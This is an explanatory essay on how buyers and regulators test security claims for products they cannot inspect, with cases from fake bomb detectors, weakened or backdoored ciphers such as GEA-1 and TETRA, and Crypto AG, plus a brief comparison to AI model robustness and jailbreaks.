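# How buyers and regulators verify security and strength claims for products that cannot be inspected

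## Why security products are hard to judge from outside

A security claim is a seller's statement that a product will resist attack. Makers of locks, ciphers, smart cards and AI models all make such claims, but the people who rely on these products can seldom inspect them. Buyers, insurers and governments therefore send products to laboratories, invite outsiders to attack them, prosecute sellers who lie and press makers to publish their designs. Such checks are older than computing. *Certification and Evaluation*, Anderson and Fuloria's essay on the economics of security testing, describes how steam boilers exploded so often after 1800 that insurers and others devised certification procedures for them. In 1894 William Merrill founded Underwriters' Laboratories, which tested fire doors and extinguishers for the insurance industry.

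Boilers fail for physical reasons, so last year's pressure test is a fair guide to this year's boiler of the same make. A cipher, however, has to withstand people who study it, look for whatever its designers overlooked and change their methods when one fails. Security engineers use the term "threat model" for a statement of who the attacker is, what he can do and what he must not achieve. Anderson and Fuloria hold that security has no meaning without one. Their example is an encryption system for industrial equipment that keeps the control signals confidential but lets anyone knock the devices offline. Whether such a product is "secure" depends on whether its owner was worried about eavesdropping or outages.

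### Four obstacles to inspection

Some products are hard to inspect because they are sealed. Makers of smart cards, the plastic cards whose chips hold secret keys for banks and phone companies, build them so that even the cardholder cannot easily get at the chip's contents. Sellers of the GT200 bomb detector only warned users that opening it could damage the sensitive technology inside, according to Thai PBS World's *GT200*.

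A product can be hard to judge because its maker keeps the design secret. The buyer may take the product apart, but the maker won't show him the source code or the cipher's specification. Makers often have commercial reasons for secrecy that have little to do with attackers. Anderson points out in *Why Information Security is Hard* that an obscure proprietary design locks customers in and raises the cost of making compatible products.

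Customers of an online service never hold the product. They send requests to the vendor's machines and get answers back. Anderson's early example was Microsoft Passport, a sign-on service in which websites redirected their visitors to a central server that Microsoft ran. Most people now use AI models the same way, and the vendor can change what runs on the server without telling them.

The last obstacle is complexity, and neural networks are the extreme case. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers (often many billions of them) that an automatic training process adjusts. Even if a company publishes every weight, a reader cannot tell by reading them how the model will respond to a hostile request.

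In black-box testing, testers see only a product's inputs and outputs. White-box access lets them examine its internals, meaning its source code, circuit design or model weights, even if these are normally sealed, protected as a trade secret or kept on a vendor's server. However, access to a model's weights does not make them understandable.

### Function claims and strength claims

How much these obstacles matter depends on what the seller claims. A function claim is that a product does something, which ordinary use or a blind trial can test. A strength claim is that the product resists people trying to defeat it. *The Market for Silver Bullets* (Grigg, 2008) illustrates the difference with a burglar alarm. The owner can set the alarm, reset it and hear it beep, but none of this shows that it will stop burglaries. The owner could hire a burglar to test it, but would not know whether that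 burglar was competent or honest, or whether the next one would use the same method.

The same division applies to claims about AI. The claim that a model can translate a contract is a function claim. A claim about a model's robustness is a strength claim, because robustness is the degree to which the model keeps behaving as intended when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. Developers also add safeguards, which are training, filters or monitoring meant to stop an AI system from giving harmful help. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Millions of customers may use a model every day without attempting a jailbreak, so their satisfaction is no evidence of how well it would resist one.

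The trade in fake bomb detectors showed that function claims can be false on a large scale too. The ADE 651 and the GT200 were plastic handgrips with a swivelling antenna and no battery, which supposedly pointed towards explosives or drugs at long range. James McCormick's company sold over 7,000 devices of the ADE type for $2,500 to $30,000 each, according to the judge's sentencing remarks in *R -v- James McCormick* (Hone, 2013). McCormick had based them on a novelty golf ball finder, according to *British man gets 10 years in jail for selling fake bomb detectors* (Los Angeles Times, 2013).

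Testers could find out whether the GT200 detector worked without opening it. On 14 February 2010 Thai government testers hid explosives in one of four boxes and asked operators to find them. The operators chose the right box 4 times in 20, according to Reuters' *THAILAND* (2010). Guessing would score 5 on average. By the binomial formula, someone guessing would get four or more right in about 77 per cent of such 20-try tests, whereas a detector that picked the right box only half the time would score four or fewer in about 0.6 per cent.

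A Mexican test the following year shows why so many soldiers believed in the GT200. *Effectiveness of the GT200 Molecular Detector* (Mochán and Ramírez-Solís, 2013) describes the test, which a judge in a drug case ordered the army to take part in. The two physicists let the soldiers place eight cardboard boxes around a disused ballroom and had them sign a statement that the conditions suited the device. First, a soldier hid more than 1,600 amphetamine pills and four bullets in plain view of the operator, who then found them with the GT200 four times out of four. The odds of doing that by luck are about 1 in 4,000. Then the operator left the room, and a team that stayed out of the operator's sight hid the sample in a box chosen by three coin tosses. Under these conditions, 3 of 20 searches succeeded, compared with the 2.5 expected by chance.

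The operators said that they were tired, that marijuana fumes from an envelope had contaminated the boxes, and that the antenna was picking out boxes next to the right one. The manual gave an error of 2 metres, but the boxes stood at least 6 metres apart. The blinding had one real flaw, since the operators changed places after every five runs and so learned the running score. However, fresh coin tosses chose each box, so the score gave no clue to the next one. A detector that worked half the time would have scored exactly three about once in a thousand tests. Mochán and Ramírez-Solís concluded that the user moves the antenna, perhaps unknowingly, towards the place where he expects to find something. A soldier at a checkpoint who already suspects a car would see the antenna point towards it.

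A Thai state science agency later took GT200s apart and found two pieces of plastic and no electronic circuits, according to The Nation's *Court dismisses fraud case over bogus GT200 bomb detectors*, but by then this added little to the evidence. Human Rights Watch's *Thailand stop using discredited explosives detector* (2010) reports that the Thai armed forces said they would keep using the device despite the blind trial, although local lawyers attributed about a tenth of arrests of suspected insurgents since 2007 to its readings.

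A detector that misses a bomb in a cardboard box will also miss one that a bomber has wrapped and disguised, so disproving the function claim also disproved any strength claim. Even if the operators had scored 20 out of 20, the Thai army would still not have known whether insurgents could learn to get explosives past the detectors.

Buyers cannot tell whether encryption software is secure just by using it. A buyer can encrypt a file, see gibberish, apply the key and get the file back, but a weak cipher passes this test as well as a strong one. Suppose a vendor uses a sound cipher but writes the program so that it picks every key from the same million possibilities. The output looks just as random, yet a thief who knows of the fault can quickly try all million keys on a laptop. If the vendor did this on purpose, the fault is a backdoor, a hidden weakness that lets anyone who knows of it defeat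 the product. A buyer could look for repeated keys, but only after suspecting this particular fault among many possible ones.

### What observation can refute

Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that a break-in can show that a password, program or device is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because its owner wants protection that lasts indefinitely. A system with no known weakness may be secure, or it may have a weakness that nobody has found yet. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, had used a password of six lowercase characters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. That record neither proves the password safe nor refutes the advice that he needs a longer one.

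One successful attack on a protected customer refutes a vendor's claim that its product is sufficient for security. No evidence can refute the claim that the product is necessary, because a critic would have to find someone who is secure without it, and nobody can show that anyone is secure. Evidence can therefore justify adding a countermeasure but never removing one, so countermeasures accumulate. Herley's example is the rule that every account needs its own strong password. To follow it for 100 accounts with random 40-bit passwords, a person must memorise 4,525 random bits (4,000 for the passwords and 525 for which password belongs to which account), which is like memorising 1,362 places of π.

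Herley considers whether makers could instead make weaker claims that can be tested. A maker can show that a product meets a list of design goals, but an attacker can still do damage with a method that isn't on the list. A maker can also claim only that the product improves outcomes, and compare customers who use it with people who do not. If the two groups fare equally well, the maker can still say that the product is like a lifeboat, which makes no difference until the ship sinks. The comparison is even harder when attacks are rare. If an attack hits one user in a million each year, researchers would probably have to watch millions of users for several years to see a difference.

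Sellers don't have to make such open-ended claims, as Herley himself partly argues. They can make a claim testable by attaching conditions to it. For example, a safe-maker might promise that one thief with hand tools cannot open the door within thirty minutes. This promise specifies a threat model, and a test under those conditions could prove it false. The conditions must be definite. Herley warns against phrases like "a sufficiently motivated attacker" because a seller can always say that the conditions were not met.

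Some security claims can be proved. Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two strangers agree on a secret key over an open line, is provably secure if a certain mathematical problem is too hard for the attacker to solve. Herley notes that when designers base such a proof on the wrong assumption that an attacker cannot do something, the first successful attack exposes the error. But nothing ever exposes the opposite error of assuming an attacker can do something he cannot, so designers keep paying for a defence they don't need.

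A proof also covers only the properties its developers thought to include. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) describes the case of seL4, the small core of an operating system. Its developers backed 8,700 lines of code with 200,000 lines of proof, which covered confidentiality, meaning that a program cannot read data it has no right to read. About four years later, researchers disclosed Spectre, an attack that exploits the way processors guess which instructions will come next and run them early. This guessing causes small differences in timing, from which an attacker can infer secrets. Nobody had found a mistake in the proof's logic, but the property it established did not cover timing.

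Herley's argument therefore holds against any unqualified claim that a product is secure, and the reply gives up that claim for a narrower one that buyers or others can test. Buyers must then judge whether the attacker in the seller's threat model resembles the attackers they face, a judgment that the unqualified claim had seemed to make unnecessary.

### What the seller knows

If buyers cannot tell strong products from weak ones, the market suffers even where most sellers are honest. Anderson and Fuloria explain why with a model from the economist George Akerlof. A town has 100 used cars for sale. Fifty are reliable and worth $2,000 each, and fifty are unreliable "lemons" worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which are which, so a buyer might offer the average, $1,500. The owner of a good car would lose $500 at that price, so he keeps it unless he has to sell. The cars left on the market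 are then mostly lemons, buyers learn to offer less, and the price falls towards $1,000. Buyers who would have paid $2,000 for a reliable car can no longer find one.

Anderson had earlier applied the model to security products. A vendor who spends more on a stronger design cannot charge more for it, because a rival will make the same claims for a weaker one, so bad products drive good ones out of the market. On this view, the seller already knows what the buyer needs to know, and the remedy is to get that knowledge to the buyer. For instance, the seller could give a guarantee that would ruin him if the product were bad, or an independent laboratory could certify the product, though Anderson thinks certification goes wrong when the vendor pays the laboratory.

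Grigg disputes the premise. That buyers are ignorant, he argues, does not show that sellers are informed. The seller of a burglar alarm has no more access to next year's burglars than the customer has. Grigg sorts markets by who knows the quality of the goods:

| | Buyer knows | Buyer does not know |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller knows** | Ordinary efficient goods | Lemons (used cars) |
| **Seller does not know** | "Limes" (insurance, where customers know their own risks better than the company does) | "Silver bullets" (security) |

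"Silver bullet" is software engineers' slang for a product that people present as effective with no rational way to support the claim. Grigg thinks firms buy such products to avoid blame. After a break-in, the bad publicity can cost a company more than the theft did, and the blame falls hardest on a company that did something unusual. So each firm buys what the others buy. These shared choices become known as "best practices", and a firm that departs from them, even for something better, risks more blame than its competitors do.

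If Grigg is right, sellers don't know how strong their own products are, so a guarantee or certificate cannot pass that knowledge on to buyers, and a certificate may become one more item on the shared list. To produce the missing knowledge, Grigg wants research into ways of measuring security, less deference to best practices, and an end to companies' secrecy about their failures. He points to a California law, SB 1386, that required companies to notify people whose identity data they had lost. A large breach at the data broker ChoicePoint became public in February 2005, and many similar admissions followed within a month. Grigg suspects that such breaches had been happening all along.

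He concedes that his evidence is anecdotal and that he knows of no study testing either view. Some of the best support for his view comes from Anderson, in the same essay that treats vendors as informed. Anderson imagines a large program with a million bugs, each of which would take an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who spends 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug. A defender with the source code and 10 million hours a year finds thousands, but the chance that the attacker's bug is among them is only about 1 per cent. (Anderson gives 10 per cent, which would take ten times the hours.) Even a defender with every advantage a vendor could have therefore does not know how the attacker will get in.

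The two accounts fit different claims. McCormick was convicted of fraud for selling a worthless detector, a clear case of a market for lemons. The developers of seL4 did not know about Spectre, so a laboratory could not have obtained a warning about it from them. An AI developer is in both positions. It knows which tests it ran on a model and which results it left out of the announcement, and a guarantee, an audit or a legal duty could reveal them. But it does not know how the model will respond to a new jailbreak, and its engineers cannot work that out from the weights.

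## Secret designs and what was found when they were opened

A buyer who cannot test a strength claim can still check its wording for warning signs. In the 1990s companies began to sell encryption programs to the general public, and cryptographers noticed that sellers of bad ones used similar language in their advertisements. They called these products snake oil, after the cure-alls sold at travelling medicine shows. Robert Rothenburg wrote a first list of warning signs after a discussion on the cypherpunks mailing list, whose members wanted private citizens to have strong encryption. Curtin (1998), in *Snake Oil Warning Signs*, turned the list into a guide for non-experts choosing encryption software. Schneier (1999) described nine signs in his monthly newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, with examples from real advertisements.

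### Reading the advertisement

Some signs suggest that a vendor does not know the field. One advertisement that Schneier received described a "unique in-house developed incremental base shift algorithm", a phrase with no meaning in cryptography. Both authors distrust ciphers based on chaos theory, neural networks or some other new idea, because cryptographers accept a method only after years of trying to break it. Absurdly long keys are another sign. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker must try, and Schneier thought nobody could search all 256-bit keys without a breakthrough in physics, yet a company called Meganet advertised keys of a million bits.

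Recognizing false claims about one-time pads takes more knowledge. A one-time pad is a string of truly random bits, the same length as the message, which sender and recipient share in advance, use once and destroy. It gives provable secrecy, but the two parties must first safely exchange as many random bits as their messages will ever contain. Schneier found that most companies claiming to sell a one-time pad did not have one. Curtin explains that if an algorithm generates the bits, the product is not a one-time pad and the proof of secrecy does not apply to it.

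Another warning sign is a vendor's refusal to disclose its algorithm. Curtin advises readers to avoid secret algorithms, in line with Kerckhoffs's principle, the nineteenth-century rule that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Vendors say that publication would help hackers, but Curtin answers that hackers can take the program apart anyway. A proprietary design also locks customers in, as Anderson pointed out, which gives even a competent vendor a motive for secrecy. Schneier therefore goes too far when he writes that a company that won't discuss its algorithms can only have something to hide. Curtin allows that a specialist firm may have a sound algorithm that it shows only under a non-disclosure agreement, though he wonders how a non-expert could tell which firms deserve that trust.

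The lists also cover evidence that proves nothing. No standard defines "military grade", and a vendor that cites unnamed security experts gives the buyer nothing to check. Magazine reviewers rarely have a cryptographer to consult. Schneier's newsletter described WinXFiles, an image viewer that reviewers had rated highly even though it stored a thinly disguised copy of the user's password inside each file it encrypted. Meganet claimed to have proved that its product was as secure as a one-time pad, but the proof consisted of an explanation of how one-time pads work, a statement that the product behaved the same way, and some statistical tests. Schneier also distrusts cracking contests, in which a vendor offers a prize to anyone who breaks its product.

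One of Curtin's signs is export approval, which has little to do with the vendor's competence. The United States treated strong encryption as a munition, and vendors needed approval to export it, so Curtin reasoned that an American program with that approval was probably weak. Some companies sold two versions and weakened the one for export, usually by shortening its keys.

Both authors say the signs can mislead. Curtin warns that a reputable company sometimes markets a good product foolishly, and Schneier warns that an insecure product may show none of his nine signs. Schneier thinks most bad products come from well-meaning people, because anyone can invent a cipher that he himself cannot break. Such an inventor may advertise it modestly and sincerely.

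In 2008 journalists at the German publisher Heise found a portable hard-drive case that both lists would have missed. It unlocked with a radio tag and, according to its advertising, protected the data with 128-bit AES. AES is a published, widely studied standard, and 128 bits is a sensible key length. But the controller chip, made by Innmax, only XORed the data with a fixed 512-byte pattern, which means it flipped each bit of the data wherever the pattern had a 1. The pattern repeated across the whole disk, so anyone who could guess the contents of one block could read the rest. Innmax admitted that its chip used AES only to store the identity of the radio tag.

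According to Schneier, Axent, a larger security company, had earlier tried to pass off XOR as real encryption until somebody looked inside the compiled code. Buyers can use the warning signs to spot vendors who don't know the right terms, but someone has to open the product to catch a vendor who does.

### Weaknesses that look like accidents

Secrecy is the easiest sign to check against later events, because outsiders have since opened several widely used secret designs. In 1994 Philips, whose chip business later became NXP, introduced the MIFARE Classic, a contactless card for transport tickets and door locks. London's Oyster card and the Dutch OV-chipkaart both used it. Customers knew that its cipher had a 48-bit key but not how the cipher worked.

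In December 2007 Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz told a hacker congress in Berlin that they had recovered much of the cipher by photographing the layers of the chip under a microscope. The next year Flavio Garcia and colleagues at Radboud University in Nijmegen worked out the complete cipher by studying how cards and readers communicate. From one or two login attempts with a genuine reader, they could compute its secret key in less than a second on an ordinary computer. They could then copy a card, or restore a used card to an earlier state. NXP sued to stop them from publishing and lost.

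The key was short, the card's random numbers were predictable, and the cipher's structure let an attacker run it backwards. A designer who needed a very cheap chip in the early 1990s could have made all these choices innocently.

Outsiders also found an apparently accidental flaw in TETRA (Terrestrial Trunked Radio), a radio standard used by police forces, armies, railways and power companies. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) adopted it in 1995 and published most of it, but showed the ciphers only to manufacturers and others who signed a non-disclosure agreement. Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023) extracted three of the four ciphers from Motorola radio software. Their paper, *All cops are broadcasting*, was the first thorough public examination of TETRA and reported five vulnerabilities.

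One of the worst flaws affects every TETRA cipher. Each cipher turns a key and a counter into a keystream, a series of random-looking bits that the radio XORs with the message. Two messages must never share a keystream, because anyone who knows one message can then recover the other. TETRA's counter follows the network's clock, but base stations broadcast the time without authentication. An attacker with a fake base station can therefore set a radio's clock back and make it reuse old keystream. Meijer and colleagues did this reliably with a Motorola radio in their laboratory, though they did not try to overpower the signal of a live network.

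This flaw was in the published part of the standard, but Meijer and colleagues suspect that the secrecy of the ciphers put researchers off studying that part. But Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired the ETSI body responsible for TETRA, told Zetter in *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"* that, apart from the weakness in a cipher called TEA1, all the problems lay in the open protocol and had nothing to do with the secret algorithms. This is not quite right, because the secret part included the algorithm that hides which radio a message is for, and Meijer and colleagues broke it in 16 seconds on a graphics card.

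### Weaknesses that export rules explain

Engineers designed the cipher A5/1 in 1987 to protect calls on GSM, the European digital phone system. They soon added a weaker version, A5/2, because governments would not allow A5/1 to be exported to some countries. An approximate description of A5/1 leaked, and Anderson posted it to a newsgroup in 1994. In 1999 Marc Briceno, Ian Goldberg and David Wagner recovered both ciphers in full from a phone.

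A5/1 then protected about 130 million customers in Europe. In 2000 Alex Biryukov, Adi Shamir and Wagner showed that, after a large one-time computation, a PC could find its key in about a second from two minutes of keystream. A5/2 was much weaker. Elad Barkan, Eli Biham and Nathan Keller reported in 2003 that they could find its key in less than a second from a few dozen milliseconds of an encrypted call. Phones used the same key for both ciphers, so an attacker who got a phone to switch to A5/2 could also decrypt calls it had made with A5/1.

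Nobody disputes that A5/2 was deliberately weak, but it is less clear whether A5/1 was. Anderson's 1994 message described a quarrel among NATO's signals agencies about whether GSM encryption should be strong. Briceno and his colleagues found that the systems they examined set ten of the 64 key bits to zero, which cut the number of keys an attacker had to try by a factor of about a thousand.

The evidence of intent is stronger for GEA-1, which ETSI's expert group designed in 1998 for GPRS, the system that gave many people their first mobile internet connection. In 2011, Nohl and Luca Melette worked out parts of the design and demonstrated an attack on stage, but did not release the details. Beierle, Derbez and colleagues later got the complete design from a source who wished to stay anonymous, and published the first full analysis in *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and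 GEA-2* (2021).

GEA-1 scrambles its 64-bit key into a 64-bit seed and loads the seed into three registers of 31, 32 and 33 bits. The shortest and longest registers hold 64 bits between them but can start in only 2⁴⁰ joint states, about 17 million times fewer than the nearly 2⁶⁴ expected for their size. The reduction comes from how the loading rule interacts with the registers' wiring. Beierle and colleagues broke a session in 25 minutes on four large server processors, using a 46 GiB table they had prepared in advance.

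They then tested whether this could have happened by chance by drawing a million random pairs of registers with the same lengths and measuring how many bits each pair lost. The worst pair lost nine bits, while GEA-1 loses 24. Amzaleg and Dinur also conclude, in *Refined Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Ciphers GEA-1 and GEA-2*, that the designers presumably hid the weakness on purpose.

The motive is inferred, since Beierle and colleagues have no document that sets a 40-bit limit for GEA-1, but the inference is a good one. ETSI's own report on the design required that the algorithm "should be generally exportable". A French decree of the same year let people use and import a cipher without authorisation if an attacker could search all its keys in 2⁴⁰ trials. Six organisations spent 429 working days on the project, and the evaluators declared the algorithm adequate against eavesdropping on GPRS.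 For a reader who knew Curtin's rule about export approval, ETSI's report would have given more reason for suspicion than for confidence.

ETSI banned GEA-1 from new phones in 2013. Beierle and colleagues tested phones from 2016 to 2018, including an iPhone XR and a Samsung Galaxy S9, and found that every one still supported it. Even when the phone company uses a stronger cipher, an attacker with a false base station may be able to replay an old login, make the phone answer with GEA-1, and recover the key that protected the earlier session. The researchers found no planted weakness in the successor, GEA-2, but estimated that they could break it in about four months on the same hardware if they knew 1,600 bytes of keystream. ETSI decided that future phones should drop GEA-2 as well, according to Ruhr University Bochum (2021).

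TETRA's TEA1 cipher has a cruder weakness. Manufacturers advertised an 80-bit key, but the cipher begins by compressing it into a 32-bit register, which leaves about 4.3 billion possibilities. Meijer and colleagues searched all of them in 52 seconds on a gaming graphics card. At the same speed, an 80-bit search would take about 460 million years. A seven-minute computation recovered the full key, which is valid across the whole network. Industrial companies around the world use TEA1 to control pipelines, railways and electricity grids, and some police forces and armies outside Europe use it too.

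Murgatroyd told Zetter that a key with 80 bits of real strength would not have been exportable. ETSI's expert group, which then had government members, designed the cipher without consulting the TETRA project and then handed it over. Murgatroyd thought that 32 bits had probably been enough 25 years earlier. Figures that Curtin reproduced from a report on key lengths make this doubtful. In late 1995, a $400 chip could find a 40-bit key in five hours. If each trial took as long, the same chip could have found a 32-bit key in about 70 seconds, because there are 256 times fewer keys to try.

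An ETSI spokeswoman told Zetter that the radio vendors knew of the reduction and could have advised their customers. Meijer and colleagues think the non-disclosure agreements instead kept users and system integrators ignorant, while hostile governments probably had the specification. Murgatroyd also suggested that customers should have inferred from the existence of several ciphers that some were weaker than others. Zetter replied that a power company sees only the radio it is allowed to buy.

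In 2023 Meijer and colleagues suggested end-to-end encryption as a remedy for TEA1's users. This optional second layer protects a message all the way from one radio to another. They warned that they could not vouch for it because its suppliers kept the designs secret. ETSI made the same suggestion without the warning in Critical Comms' *Five TETRA vulnerabilities found, as full findings released*.

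The three researchers then opened one of these products and presented seven further vulnerabilities at a security conference in August 2025. Black Hat's *2 Cops 2 Broadcasting* (2025) describes end-to-end encryption as the protection for TETRA's most sensitive users, such as intelligence agencies and special forces. The Stack reported that one version nominally used AES with a 128-bit key but cut the key's effective strength to 56 bits. Amateurs had broken DES, a 56-bit cipher, in less than a day by 1999, according to Schneier's newsletter that year. Another flaw let an attacker without the key insert false voice messages that sounded genuine to the recipient.

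The researchers had taken the algorithm from a radio made by Sepura. According to a news report quoted in *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios* (Schneier, 2025), it was unclear who used the weak version or whether they knew it was weak. Midnight Blue, the researchers' company, advised all users of end-to-end encryption to find out which version they had.

### Backdoors and the problem of intent

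In February 2020 The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported, citing a classified CIA history, that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, in 1970. The agencies had the company sell rigged machines to many of its customers, who included more than 120 governments over the years. The Germans left in the 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018.

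Suspicions were public long before that. Schneier's 1999 newsletter stated as fact that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, had subverted Crypto AG. According to the Post, the Argentine government suspected its own machines after the Falklands War of 1982, but a company representative assured it that the main model was "unbreakable", and it kept buying them.

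Even an engineer who opens a product and finds a flaw may be unable to tell whether it is deliberate. Several encryption companies told Schneier off the record that an NSA official had offered them easier export approval if they added a backdoor. The backdoor could be a poor random-number generator or a few key bits leaked in each message, so that anyone who found it would take it for a mistake. All said they had refused, but Schneier points out that a company that had accepted would be unlikely to admit to the conversation.

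A design can also look rigged without any known way to exploit it. TEA3, the TETRA cipher for emergency services outside Europe, relies on a lookup table in which two different inputs give the same output, something cipher designers normally avoid. One cryptographer told Zetter that this suggested a deliberate backdoor and predicted that someone would publish an attack within a year. British government cryptographers had assured Murgatroyd that it was harmless, though Zetter thought they would have said so regardless.

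Alich, Askeland and colleagues, in *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1*, later found another oddity in the cipher. The register that holds TEA3's 80-bit key splits into two 40-bit halves, so it repeats itself after about 2⁴⁰ steps instead of a possible 2⁸⁰. If the cipher's counter had at least 32 bits, an attacker could use this to recover about three quarters of all keys faster than by general methods, but the counter has only 29. They could not turn either oddity into a practical attack, and they don't claim to know whether either was intentional.

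ETSI rejects the word "backdoor" even for TEA1, saying that export law determined its strength. Alich and colleagues call the question debatable, because the weakness is obvious to anyone who reads the algorithm. But they add that ETSI could have met the export rules openly by giving the cipher a 32-bit key. The designers deliberately weakened TEA1 and hid the weakness, so it is a backdoor whatever their motive. An advertised 32-bit key would have been just as weak, but buyers would have known about the weakness.

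| Design | What buyers were told | Who relied on it | How long it stayed secret, and how it came out | What outsiders found | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIFARE Classic | 48-bit key | Transport companies, owners of office buildings | 1994 to 2008; photographs of the chip, tests on cards and readers | Key in under a second | Accident |
| A5/1 | 64-bit key | GSM callers | 1987 to 1999; a leak, then a phone | Key in about a second from two minutes of keystream | Disputed |
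| A5/2 | 64-bit key | GSM callers in export markets | About 1989 to 1999; a phone | Key in under a second from a fraction of a second of a call | Export rules |
| GEA-1 | 64-bit key | Users of early mobile internet | 1998 to 2021; partial reconstruction in 2011, then an anonymous source | 40 bits of real strength | Deliberate, probably for export |
| TEA1 | 80-bit key | Utilities, railways, some police forces and armies | 1990s to 2023; a Motorola radio | 32 bits of real strength | Export rules, according to ETSI |
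| TETRA end-to-end encryption (one version) | 128-bit AES | Unknown | Until 2025; a Sepura radio | 56 bits of real strength | Deliberate; motive not established |
| Crypto AG machines | Secure equipment from a neutral country | Over 120 governments | 1970 to 2020; a leaked CIA history | Intelligence agencies owned the maker | Backdoor |

At the time, a buyer could see only what is in the second column. A transport company with a cheap cipher, a railway with an export cipher and a foreign ministry with a rigged machine all had equipment that worked and a supplier who vouched for it. The cause of the weakness matters more to whoever has to prevent the next case. An honest vendor can welcome outsiders finding a mistake, but a vendor that has agreed to hide a weakness has to keep them out. Export rules can lead an otherwise honest vendor to hide a weakness, as the secrecy about TEA1's real key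 length shows.

### Skipjack and review behind closed doors

The NSA also designed a secret cipher that turned out to be sound. In April 1993 the American government announced the Clipper chip for encrypted telephones. Two government agencies would keep a copy of each chip's key so police with a court order could listen in. The chip used Skipjack, a classified cipher with an 80-bit key. To reassure the public, the government invited five outside cryptographers to examine it: Ernest Brickell, Dorothy Denning, Stephen Kent, David Maher and Walter Tuchman.

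The panel reported in July 1993. Its members saw no significant risk that anyone would find a shortcut through the cipher, or break it within the next 30 to 40 years by trying every key. They also wrote that Skipjack's strength did not depend on keeping the design secret. The five members had only a few weeks and relied heavily on the NSA's account of its own testing, so critics had good reason to doubt that they could settle the matter.

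The government declassified Skipjack in June 1998. Biham, Biryukov and Shamir soon found an attack on a version with 31 of its 32 rounds of scrambling, though the attack was only slightly faster than trying every key. This left a margin of only one round, but the panel's judgment of the cipher has held up, since nobody has published a practical attack on all 32 rounds.

Clipper had a flaw that the panel's report on the cipher did not cover. Each chip sent a data field with the call that identified the key police would need to request. The receiving chip worked only if a 16-bit checksum in this field was correct. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories showed that a user could generate false fields until one passed, since there are only 65,536 possible checksums. On a prototype card this took about 42 minutes on average. The user could then talk with the full protection of Skipjack, and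 the field would be useless to police. Blaze did this by black-box testing, without seeing the cipher.

Blaze's attack refuted the government's claim that criminals could not use Clipper without leaving the police a way in. Callers got strong encryption with or without the attack. The five reviewers had assessed security against eavesdroppers, while Blaze considered an attack by the phone's own user.

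Skipjack's history shows that a small group working in secret can judge a cipher correctly. GEA-1 also had invited evaluators, who called it adequate. An outsider comparing the two reports in the 1990s could have preferred Skipjack's, because its evaluators signed it and made specific predictions, while ETSI's evaluators wrote of adequate security for one kind of use. But the outsider could not have checked either report without waiting five years for Skipjack to be published and 23 for the full analysis of GEA-1. Even publication would not have guaranteed an answer, since experts argued for years about Dual EC DRBG, a published random-number generator with a suspected NSA backdoor.

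The cases in the table cannot show how often secret designs are weak. Sound secret designs attract less notice because researchers choose targets they expect to break, and a team that spends a year on a secret cipher and finds nothing has little to publish. But some people who find a weakness keep it to themselves. According to Meijer and colleagues, researchers at Ruhr University Bochum had obtained TEA1 from an anonymous source and seen its flaw before the 2023 paper, but did not intend to publish. Murgatroyd told Zetter that he knew of no attacks on TETRA, and she answered that an intelligence agency would not announce one.

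The three ciphers that Meijer and colleagues recovered are a fairer sample, though a tiny one, because the researchers chose a radio whose software they thought they could access and took whatever ciphers its published software contained. TEA1 had 32 bits of real strength, and TEA3 had features that nobody can yet explain or exploit. They found no serious weakness in TEA2, the cipher used by European police forces. For more than twenty years, ETSI had publicly described all three as ciphers with 80-bit keys.

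## Open design and public review

Curtin's advice to avoid secret algorithms is based on Kerckhoffs's principle. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer, published six rules for military ciphers. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, was that a cipher should not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, later stated the same assumption as "the enemy knows the system".

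Designs are hard to keep secret because soldiers lose equipment, employees take bribes, and anyone can buy a commercial product and take it apart. If a key leaks, its owner can choose another, and Kerckhoffs's third rule was that users must be able to change keys at will. But if a product's strength depends on a secret design and the design leaks, the owner has to replace the product. London and the Netherlands both later issued transport cards with a different chip after researchers broke the secret cipher in the MIFARE Classic.

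Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should remain secure even if its design is disclosed. It does not require designers to disclose their systems, though people often read it that way. Skipjack met the principle while it was still classified, as its later publication confirmed. A military agency can follow the principle and still keep its ciphers secret to make an enemy's work harder.

Open design means publishing how a product works and withholding only keys or similar small secrets. The case for it also depends on outsiders being able to find mistakes that the designers missed. They do this through public review, in which outside experts examine the design and are free to report what they find.

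Schneier argued in 1999 that no company outside the military could afford to evaluate a new cipher by itself. He compared IPsec and PPTP, two protocols for protecting traffic between a company's offices. A committee had developed IPsec in the open since 1992, and outsiders broke some of the proposals before they reached the standard. Microsoft designed PPTP internally, and in 1998 Schneier's consulting firm found serious flaws in its authentication, hash functions and key generation. Schneier and Niels Ferguson also wrote a harsh evaluation of IPsec, which they thought too complex for anyone to analyse properly, but they still rated it far above PPTP.

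### DES: a published cipher with unpublished reasons

Designers can publish a cipher without explaining their design choices. In 1977 the American government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which IBM had designed with advice from the NSA. Anyone could read the algorithm, but IBM and the NSA would not explain how they had chosen its S-boxes, the lookup tables that provide much of its strength, and critics suspected a backdoor.

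In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a method that tracks how a difference between two messages changes as they pass through a cipher. It easily broke several other ciphers, but DES resisted it unusually well. Even their best attack on DES needed the encryptions of 2⁴⁷ messages chosen by the attacker. In 1994 Don Coppersmith of IBM explained that the design team had known about the method since 1974 and had chosen the S-boxes to resist it. IBM kept this secret because the NSA feared that publishing the reasons for the design would reveal a technique that worked against other countries' ciphers.

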